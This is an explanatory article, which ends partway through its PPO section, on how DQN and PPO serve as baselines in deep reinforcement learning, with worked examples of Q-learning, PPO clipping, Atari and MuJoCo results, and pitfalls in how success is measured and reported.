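# PPO and DQN as baselines for judging when deep reinforcement learning succeeds

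## What reinforcement learning is and what counts as success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well the action turned out, and shifts its behaviour toward actions that have brought higher numbers. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, and researchers use it to play video games, control robots and manage communication networks.

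The usual baselines in deep reinforcement learning are two algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that Google DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) listed 18 popular software libraries for deep reinforcement learning, of which 16 include DQN and 16 include PPO. Researchers often test a new algorithm, or a new theory of when deep reinforcement learning works, against one or both. How much such a comparison proves depends on how it defines success.

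### A corridor of four squares

A simple example of a reinforcement learning problem is a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4. The learning program, or agent, starts on square 1. Everything outside the agent is the environment. Each square is a state, and at every step the agent picks one of two actions, left or right. Going left from square 1 leaves it where it is. The environment then returns the next state and a reward, which is 1 for stepping onto square 4 and 0 for any other step. After three steps the episode ends and the agent goes back to square 1 for another try. The number of steps in an episode, here 3, is the horizon.

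States, actions, rewards and the rules for how each action changes the state make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the formal model used in nearly all of this research. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the history matters, the state has to include it.

The return is the total reward in an episode. In the corridor, right-right-right has a return of 1 and every other sequence has a return of 0. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

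$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps right give a return of $0 + 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$. The agent's task is to make the return large, which can mean giving up immediate reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone relaying signals for a crowd on the ground. Hovering over the crowd gives the most immediate reward, but a drone with a low battery does better over the whole mission if it leaves to recharge.

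A policy is a rule for choosing actions. "Always go right" is one; "toss a coin at every step" is another. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state onward if the agent follows that policy. The Q-function is slightly more detailed. It gives the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} R_{t'}(s_{t'},a_{t'}) \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right].$$

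Here $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the horizon, and the sum adds the rewards from step $t$ to the end, without a discount. Suppose an agent following the coin-tossing policy starts an episode on square 1. If it goes right first, it still needs the next two tosses to come up "right", so the Q-value of "right" is 1/4. If it goes left first, it can no longer reach square 4 in time, so the Q-value of "left" is 0. The value of the starting square is the average of the two, 1/8. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value at each step. DQN learns an estimate of this function, while PPO adjusts the policy directly.

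### Chance, exploration and size

The corridor so far is deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the floor is slippery, so that each move has a one-in-five chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was, the environment becomes stochastic. "Always go right" is still the best policy, but its expected return falls to $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. Each episode still ends with a return of 1 or 0, so judging a policy takes many episodes.

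An agent in a deterministic environment can also memorise a list of actions and replay it without reference to the state. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that the standard Atari software is fully deterministic, and that an algorithm can score highly in it by memorising good trajectories. In a stochastic environment, a single random outcome can put the agent in a state that the list doesn't account for.

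The agent can't learn anything until it finds a reward by chance. A common exploration method, $\epsilon$-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise takes a random one. Until the first reward arrives, no action looks better than another, so the agent in effect chooses uniformly at random. In the four-square corridor, one episode in eight succeeds. With 21 squares and a horizon of 20, the chance falls to one in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. At 20 steps per episode, the first success takes about 21 million steps on average. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyzes a harsher corridor, where one wrong move ends the episode, and derives the same exponential growth.

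Planned exploration, which theorists call "strategic", keeps track of what the agent has not yet tried and steers toward it. One such algorithm, R-MAX, treats every untried action as though it led to the largest possible reward. In a deterministic MDP, each episode then either earns the best return or tries at least one new state-action pair, which caps the number of steps at states × actions × horizon. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) cites this bound, which comes to $21 \times 2 \times 20 = 840$ steps for the long corridor. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) attributes the difference between planned and random exploration to random methods never ruling out actions that experience has already shown to be bad. The experiments in *EUBRL* (2025) still test for this difference with DeepSea,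 a task on which $\epsilon$-greedy may need exponentially many episodes.

Practitioners still use random exploration, though one would expect them to have dropped it long ago. PPO and DQN both rely on it and often succeed anyway, in environments with horizons far longer than 20. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, treat this as one of two gaps between theory and practice, the other being the use of neural networks.

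For the corridor, a Q-function fits in a table with eight entries, four squares times two actions (or 24, with a separate entry for each of the three steps). Tables quickly become impractical for larger environments. When Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan listed every state of some common benchmark environments, the counts reached tens of millions, even with episodes limited to at most 200 steps. A neural network replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters. It takes the state as input and outputs estimated Q-values or action probabilities. The agent never visits most states, so the network also has to generalise, giving sensible outputs for states that resemble those the agent has visited. However, theory is much less useful for predicting what the network will learn, particularly when the network's own choices determine the data for its next round of training.

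### Where researchers run the tests

Researchers often compare algorithms in four families of environments.

- Atari means the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than 60 games for the Atari 2600 console, from the paddle game Pong to the labyrinth of Montezuma's Revenge.
- MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which agents control jointed bodies, such as the two-legged runner HalfCheetah.
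- Procgen is a set of video games with computer-generated levels, so that an agent can meet levels it has never played.
- MiniGrid consists of small grid worlds, many of them built to test exploration.

### Three meanings of success

The easiest claim to make is that an algorithm beats a reference score. For Atari the usual reference is a professional human games tester. Raw scores differ wildly from game to game, so researchers rescale them:

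$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random play's score}}.$$

Random play scores 0 and the tester scores 1, or 100%. Hundal and colleagues follow a common convention of labeling anything above 1 "superhuman". *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still uses the measure, with reference scores from professional testers.

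"Superhuman" is an overstatement, however. Toromanoff and colleagues put the human world records for 58 Atari games on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%. The median for Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, was about 200%. When they changed the scale so that 100% meant the world record, Rainbow's originally published scores had a median of 4.2% and exceeded the record in two games.

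A stricter standard is the best possible return. In the corridor, it is easy to check that this is 1. Nobody knows the figure for a full Atari game, where a world record gives only a lower bound. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan therefore used 155 shortened environments, small enough to list every state and compute the optimum exactly. Once the optimum is known, researchers can measure an algorithm's sample complexity, which is the number of environment steps it needs to find an optimal policy. Because training results vary by chance, their definition uses the smallest number of steps that gives at least an even chance of success. They estimate this number by training several times and taking the median. If three runs out of five reach the optimum, after one, two and three million steps, and the other two never do, the estimate is three million. For stochastic environments, the later paper requires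 only a policy within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best, found with a chosen probability.

It also matters whether an algorithm succeeds on most seeds, because luck can make two runs of identical code produce very different results. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting parameters and the agent's exploratory moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) notes that reusing a seed does not always reproduce a run, because graphics processors add some randomness.

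The three standards can lead to different conclusions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose random play in a game scores 100, the human tester scores 1,100, and the best possible play scores 10,000. A researcher trains two algorithms on the game with five seeds each.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A, raw score | 4,600 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 400 | 1,300 |
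| Algorithm A, human-normalised | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Algorithm B, raw score | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Algorithm B, human-normalised | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Algorithm A has a higher mean score than both the human tester and algorithm B. But four of its five runs score well below the tester, so someone who trains it once will probably get an agent worse than a person. Even its best run earns less than half the maximum score. Algorithm B is also far from the maximum, but it beats the tester in every run. A paper that reported only the means would rank A above B, which is the wrong order for most purposes.

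Real experiments are prone to this problem because they use few seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that five or fewer runs per task had been common since DQN, largely because more runs would take too much computing time. Five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how the number of seeds affects precision, using eight environments with 20 seeds each. It tracked the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of plausible values for the true mean. With two seeds, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side, compared with 40% for three seeds and 22% for five. So at five seeds, a 10% lead over a rival could easily be noise. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that 38 did not discuss repeated training runs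 or the variation between them.

### Why a score needs a baseline

Suppose a new algorithm reaches a human-normalised score of 1.5 in a game. If PPO reaches 3 with the same amount of training, the new algorithm is worse than PPO at that game. If PPO and DQN both stay at 0, it has succeeded where both baselines failed. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases because it depends on both the quality of the algorithm and the difficulty of the game. Human normalisation doesn't fully correct for difficulty, since a game that is hard for people may be easy for a machine. Running a standard algorithm in the same environment gives some idea of the difficulty.

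This only works if both algorithms are tested under the same rules, because even small differences in the rules can change scores a lot. In easy Atari games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in line with playing time. Toromanoff and colleagues note that a 30-minute limit therefore yields about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Results also depend on which score researchers report. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined two algorithms, CURL and DER, on a version of the Atari benchmark that allows only two to three hours of play per game. CURL had appeared better, but its published result used the maximum over several evaluations instead of the usual measure, performance at the end of training. When DER was scored the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result.

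Toromanoff and colleagues also retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions, including random repeats of the agent's previous action. Rainbow's median score on the world-record scale fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. That 1.6-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. A researcher who copies a baseline score from an older paper could therefore mistake the effect of a rule change for several years of progress.

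## DQN on 49 Atari games

DQN became a baseline because of one experiment. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained it on 49 Atari games and reported that it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. The algorithm combines Q-learning, an older method, with a neural network and adds two techniques that make training more stable.

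### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the Q-function of the best policy, written $Q^*$, without knowing that policy in advance. It relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the best achievable return into the next reward and everything after it:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the maximum picks the best action there. $Q^*$ is unknown, so the agent uses its current estimates on the right-hand side. After each step it computes a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and moves its estimate for the chosen action part of the way toward that target. If the episode has ended, the target is just $r$. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

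In the four-square corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and every estimate starting at 0, the first successful episode changes only the estimate for going right from square 3, which moves toward 1. In the next successful episode, the target for going right from square 2 is also positive, because the estimate for square 3 is now above 0. If the agent keeps repeating the route, the estimates for going right from squares 3, 2 and 1 approach 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

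### From a table to a network

A table can't hold an entry for every possible Atari screen, so DQN replaces the table with a convolutional network, which uses small filters to scan an image for local patterns. Some objects appear only in every other frame, so DQN first merges each frame with the one before it by taking the brighter value of each pixel. It then converts the result from colour to greyscale and shrinks it from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84. The network's input is a stack of four such images, because a single image of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

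The network has three convolutional layers followed by a layer of 512 units, with about 1.5 million parameters in total. It has one output for each available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass gives all the Q-values for a state. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it on the frames in between.

Training then runs as a loop:

1. The agent picks an action by $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. The chance of a random action falls from 100% to 10% over the first million steps and stays there.
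2. It stores the transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, which holds the most recent million transitions.
3. On every fourth step, it draws 32 transitions at random from the buffer.
4. It computes a target for each of them with the target network, an older copy of the main network.
5. It adjusts the main network to bring its estimates closer to the targets.
6. Every 10,000 steps, it copies the main network's parameters into the target network.

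With $\theta$ for the main network's parameters, $\theta^-$ for the target network's and $D$ for the buffer, the loss that step 5 reduces is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right].$$

Mnih and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. During training they also clipped rewards to between −1 and 1. In most games this turns every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1, because the smallest scoring events are already at least that large. Clipping let them use one learning rate for all games, but it means DQN can't tell a large reward from a small one.

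### One update with numbers

Consider a made-up transition from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The agent moves left and a brick breaks, for a reward of 1. The main network's estimate for "left" was 2.0. For the next state, the target network outputs 2.1 for "left", 2.5 for "stay" and 1.8 for "right". The target is therefore

$$1 + 0.99 \times 2.5 = 3.475,$$

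and the error is 1.475. DQN limits the error used in the update to the range from −1 to 1, so that one surprising transition can't change the network too much. Each parameter then moves in proportion to this error, the learning rate (0.00025) and the parameter's influence on the output for "left". If raising some parameter by 1 would raise that output by 0.4, plain gradient descent adds $0.00025 \times 1 \times 0.4 = 0.0001$ to it. DQN's actual optimiser, RMSProp, also rescales the step according to the size of recent gradients.

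The estimate for "left" ends up slightly higher. Many other estimates probably rise too, because all states and actions share the same parameters. This side effect causes much of the trouble in deep Q-learning, and it doesn't occur when the estimates are stored in a table.

### Why DQN needs a target network and a replay buffer

Consecutive screens look almost identical, so an update that raises the value of one usually raises the value of the next. Suppose a series of updates raises the estimate for "left" from 2.0 to 2.1, and the best value in the next state from 2.5 to 2.6. If the main network computed its own targets, the new target would be $1 + 0.99 \times 2.6 = 3.574$, and the gap between the target and the estimate would shrink only from 1.475 to 1.474. With a separate target network, the target stays at 3.475 until the next copy, and the gap shrinks to 1.375.

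The feedback can also make the estimates grow without limit. Suppose a "network" with a single parameter $w$ gives state A a value of $w$ and state B a value of $2w$. All rewards are 0, so the correct $w$ is 0. An update on the step from A to B moves $w$ toward $2\gamma w$, which is further from 0 than $w$ is whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one half. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each such update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, so an initial error of 1 grows to more than 11,000 after 100 updates.

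If the agent also learned from the step out of B, which ends the episode with no reward, that update would lower $w$ by more than the other update raises it. The runaway happens when the data contain the step from A to B but not the step the current policy would take from B, for instance because an older policy acted differently there. Data from a different policy are called off-policy.

Divergence of this kind requires bootstrapping, function approximation (here, shared parameters) and off-policy data together, a combination known as the deadly triad. DQN uses all three. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats the triad as the central challenge in reinforcement learning theory, and notes that there are still no global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case. DQN's target network slows the feedback but doesn't remove it, and nothing in the algorithm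 guarantees that training will converge.

Mnih and colleagues used a replay buffer for three reasons, even though it makes the data more off-policy. The buffer holds a million steps, about 18 hours of play, during which the policy may change many times. First, drawing 32 transitions for every four new ones lets the network train on each transition about eight times on average, so it needs less new data. Second, random draws break up runs of near-identical screens. Third, a large buffer averages over many phases of the agent's behavior. Without a buffer, the current policy alone determines what the network learns from next. If "left" looks best, the agent spends its time on the left of the screen and learns only about that side, until "right" happens to look better and the data swing the other way.

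Mnih and colleagues tested the two techniques by training agents with and without each, at three learning rates, for a fifth of the usual training time. Removing either lowered scores. Kumaran and Hassabis describe the effect of removing replay as severe.

### The 2015 results

Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, using the same architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) every time. They chose the hyperparameters through an informal search on five of the games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), so the other 44 are better evidence that the algorithm is general. Besides the screen and the score, the agent received the number of available actions and, where a game has lives, the number left.

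DQN trained for 50 million steps per game, or 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play. The human tester practiced each game for around two hours. In the final test, DQN played 30 episodes of up to five minutes each, with 5% of its actions chosen at random.

DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods in 43 games. The "human-level" claim is based on the 75% threshold, which DQN passed in 29 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) lists all the scores in an appendix. In that list, DQN outscored the tester in 23 games. Its median score was 93.5% and its mean was 241%.

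| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Enduro | 0 | 309.6 | 301.8 | 97% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The top three games account for almost half of the mean. Video Pinball ranks first largely because the tester barely beat random play there, which makes the denominator of the normalised score very small. DQN's raw score was good, at about two and a half times the tester's, but the normalised score makes it look 25 times better. The median is a much better summary of the 49 games.

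Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest failure. The player has to climb down ladders and avoid a skull to fetch a key, and scores nothing on the way. Reaching the key takes about 70 decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). The task is like the long corridor, but with deadly obstacles. An agent that explores through single random actions almost never reaches the key, and until it does, its update targets rest on value estimates that no reward has informed. Mnih and colleagues cited the game as an example of the long-term planning that still defeated all existing agents.

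The scores also depend on where an episode starts. When another DeepMind team later started episodes at points taken from a human expert's games and ran them for up to 30 minutes, DQN's median fell to 47.5%. In Video Pinball it scored slightly below random play, although the human expert did worse. Part of the drop may be due to DQN having memorised action sequences, which is possible because Atari games are deterministic.

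### Reporting the best policy seen in training

Mnih and colleagues tested DQN's policy at regular intervals during training, and DQN's scores come from a final test of the version that did best, rather than the last one. When van Hasselt and colleagues replicated this procedure, they tested after every million steps, which gives 50 candidates per run.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, object that this hides instability. Suppose one algorithm climbs steadily to 900 points and stays there, while another swings between 200 and 1,000. The second wins under the best-policy rule, even though a user who stopped its training at an arbitrary moment could easily end up with a 200-point agent. They cite Centipede, where an older method called Sarsa reached a high score early and then collapsed, while DQN peaked much lower but held its level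 better.

Reporting the highest test score itself adds a further bias, because that score is partly luck. Even if all 50 policies were equally good, the highest of 50 noisy scores would typically be about two standard deviations above their true average. Testing the chosen policy again, as the 2015 study did in its final 30 episodes, removes this bias but not the advantage of choosing the policy with the highest score.

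DQN benefited from the rule in at least some games. When van Hasselt and colleagues retrained it on Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores dropped partway through training as its value estimates became far too high. Machado and colleagues propose averaging scores over the last 100 training episodes instead, and reporting the average at several points between 10 and 200 million frames. A drop in scores then lowers the reported results, at least if it lasts until one of those points.

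### Where Atari scores stand now

DQN has fallen behind newer agents, and its 2015 scores are now mostly of historical interest. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) compares DQN with newer agents on 56 games, with three seeds each. The paper's new agent, RL-D², chooses its actions with a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images. The interquartile mean (IQM) in the table is the average of the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of games with extreme scores.

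| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9.49 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| PPO | 4.47 | 1.73 | 1.90 |
| R2D2 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| RL-D² | 31.33 | 4.09 | 4.98 |

RL-D²'s median is 2.3 times DQN's in this comparison, but 4.4 times the 2015 DQN median of 0.935, because DQN's median here is nearly twice the 2015 figure. The two DQN medians aren't strictly comparable because they cover different sets of games, but a researcher who copied the old number would probably exaggerate the progress. DQN also beats R2D2, a later and more elaborate descendant of DQN, under these conditions.

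The hardest games remain hard for agents that learn from a single copy of the game. Lintunen and Machado tested their agent, Wayfarer, on ten games chosen for difficult exploration or long delays before rewards. Wayfarer can choose single actions or "options", which are skills lasting many steps that it discovers for itself. Within the first 6% of training on Private Eye, it learned an option that reaches a gun the player needs, which takes about 600 correct decisions. After 200 million frames, the amount DQN had in 2015, Wayfarer's median over the ten games was 0.69. It beat Rainbow and IQN, both descendants of DQN, and roughly matched DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and collects data from several copies at once. None of these agents achieved a positive score in Pitfall!.

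### Why DQN is still a baseline

Lintunen and Machado didn't include plain DQN in their comparison, and it would be too weak a baseline for a claim to the best score on Atari. Wayfarer still uses DQN's Q-learning, replay buffer and target network, along with later refinements. DQN is useful for measuring what one new component contributes because it has so few others. Van Hasselt and colleagues, for example, changed only the formula for the target and kept all of DQN's settings. The median rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, and they could attribute the gain to that change with some confidence, which would be much harder in a system with a dozen interacting parts.

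DQN is also easy to reuse. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies which transitions an agent should replay, and its Atari experiments run the ready-made DQN from CleanRL, a public code library, on 56 games. But codebases differ in their details, so the DQN in one paper may not be quite the same program as the DQN in another.

DQN is also a useful baseline for theorists because it explores only through random actions. Its successes and failures can therefore test any theory about when random exploration is enough. A stronger agent that plans its exploration or discovers skills would be less informative on that question.

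Even papers that don't include DQN often normalise their Atari scores with the random and human results that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. *ANO* (2026), which proposes a new way to optimise policies, does so for most of its scores.

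## PPO on simulated robots and Atari games

DQN chooses an action by comparing Q-values, so it needs a short list of actions. An Atari joystick provides one, but a robot's motor accepts any torque within a range. PPO can handle both because its network outputs the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action in an Atari game, and the centre of a bell curve for each motor in a robot. The agent then draws each motor's torque at random from its curve. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and 49 Atari games.

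### The policy gradient

PPO belongs to the policy gradient methods, which adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases the expected return. They estimate this direction by averaging over a batch of $N$ recent steps:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient term points toward parameters that make the chosen action $a_t$ more likely. The factor $\hat{A}_t$ estimates the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The update makes the action more likely if this estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative. For the coin-tossing policy in the four-square corridor, the starting square has a value of 1/8 and going right has a Q-value of 1/4, so the advantage is +1/8 for right and −1/8 for left.

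Using raw returns instead of advantages would give the same update direction on average, but with much more noise. Suppose every episode of a game earns about 1,000 points, and one action leads to 1,010 while another leads to 990. With raw returns, each update raises the probability of whichever action the agent tried, and the better action becomes the more probable one only over many samples. With advantages of +10 and −10, updates raise the probability of the better action and lower that of the worse one from the start.

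### Estimating the advantage

Nobody knows the true advantage, so PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state. The usual way to turn the critic's output into advantages is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the critic's error at each step and adds up the errors from that step onward, with shrinking weights:

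$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the critic values squares 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent goes right three times. The errors are

- $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.17$ for the first step,
- $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.24$ for the second,
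- $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ for the third, which ends the episode.

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of the first step is 0.17. This estimate has little noise, but it is wrong whenever the critic is wrong about squares 1 and 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is $0.17 + 0.9 \times 0.24 + 0.81 \times 0.4 = 0.71$, which equals the discounted return minus the critic's value for square 1. A bad critic then does not bias the policy gradient, but the first step gets credit for two later moves that may have been lucky. The 2017 experiments used $\lambda = 0.95$, which gives 0.67 here.

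### The clipped objective

A basic policy gradient method uses each batch for one update and then throws it away. Repeating the update on the same batch would save data, but it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. After the first update, the data also come from a policy that no longer exists. PPO corrects for this by weighting each step by a ratio, the action's new probability divided by its old one:

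$$\rho_t = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the current policy, with parameters $\theta$. If an action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio is 1.2.

An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), maximises ratio times advantage under a limit on how far the policy may move. It measures the distance with the KL divergence, a number that grows as two probability distributions become less alike. Enforcing the limit takes a complicated calculation at every update. PPO drops the limit and changes the objective:

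$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. The parameter $\epsilon$, typically 0.2, sets the width of the range and is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in $\epsilon$-greedy. The table shows four cases for an action whose old probability was 0.5.

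| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Smaller value | Effect of this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| +2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises the probability |
| −2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 0.65 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Lowers the probability |

In the first row, the action was good and its probability has already risen by 30%. The clipped value stays at 2.4 however much further the probability rises, so the gradient is zero and the sample no longer affects the update. The same happens in the third row, where the action was bad and its probability has already fallen far enough. In the other two rows, the policy has moved the wrong way. The minimum is then the unclipped value, so the sample contributes its full gradient until the policy has reversed that move.

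### One round of training

PPO alternates between collecting data and learning from them. In the 2017 Atari experiments, each round had four steps:

1. Eight copies of the game ran in parallel for 128 steps each under the current policy, which gave 1,024 transitions.
2. The algorithm computed an advantage for every transition.
3. It split the batch into four parts of 256 and made one update with each. It went through the whole batch three times, for 12 updates in all.
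4. It discarded the batch and started again with the new policy.

Clipping has no effect on the first of the 12 updates, because the old and new policies are still identical and every ratio is 1. For the simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues used 2,048 steps per round, split into minibatches of 64, and made ten passes over them, for a total of 320 updates per round.

When the policy and the critic share a network, a single objective trains both:

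$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1\left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right].$$

The middle term penalises the critic's errors. $S$ is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the policy always picks the same one. Rewarding entropy keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. The entropy bonus had a weight of 0.01 in the Atari experiments and was not used in the MuJoCo experiments.

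### What clipping does not guarantee

Clipping removes the gradient that would push a probability further outside the allowed range, but the probability can still end up there. A single large update can carry it past the edge. Because all states share parameters, updates for other states can also push it further out, and nothing pulls it back once its own gradient is zero. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that PPO's largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit on a simulated humanoid.

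The new policy can move far from the old one even when the ratio stays inside the range, as *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proved. The ratio covers only the action the agent took. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent takes the first. If an update changes them to 0.5, 0.001 and 0.499, the ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.5, far above the limit of 0.07 that TRPO used in the humanoid experiment.

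In practice the average KL divergence often stays small anyway, as it did for PPO on the humanoid. This may be due more to the learning rate than to clipping. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed clipping, used a small learning rate, and still found small average changes on all eight MuJoCo tasks it tested. Many current codebases add a separate safeguard. They often stop reusing a batch once the measured KL divergence grows too large, according to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026).

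### The 2017 tests on simulated robots

Schulman and colleagues first compared versions of the objective on seven MuJoCo tasks, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They trained each version for a million steps with three seeds per task. They then averaged the return over the last 100 episodes and rescaled it so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1.

| Version of the objective | Average over the seven tasks |
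|---|---|
| Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.76 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best of three settings | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best of four settings | 0.72 |
| Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 0.70 |
| Neither clipping nor a penalty | −0.39 |

Without clipping, the average score is worse than that of random play, but only because of HalfCheetah. If the other six tasks averaged 0 or more, HalfCheetah must have averaged −2.7 or less, so the overall average is a poor guide to how the unclipped version did elsewhere. The score also comes from one learning rate and ten passes per batch, and the 2021 result suggests that clipping can be unnecessary at gentler settings. Clipping's lead over the KL penalties is much smaller, and with three seeds per task it could be partly luck.

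Schulman and colleagues then compared PPO with five other methods, again at a million steps: TRPO, the cross-entropy method, a basic policy gradient with an adaptive step size, and the actor-critic algorithm A2C with and without a trust region. PPO did best on almost all of the tasks, but it had an advantage because they had chosen $\epsilon = 0.2$ on the same seven tasks. None of the other methods learned from a replay buffer, although DDPG, which does so for continuous actions, had existed since 2015.

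### The 2017 tests on Atari

Schulman and colleagues compared PPO on Atari with A2C, which uses each batch once, and ACER, a more complicated actor-critic method with a replay buffer. They trained all three on 49 games for 40 million frames, with three seeds per game, and counted the games on which each algorithm did best under two scoring rules.

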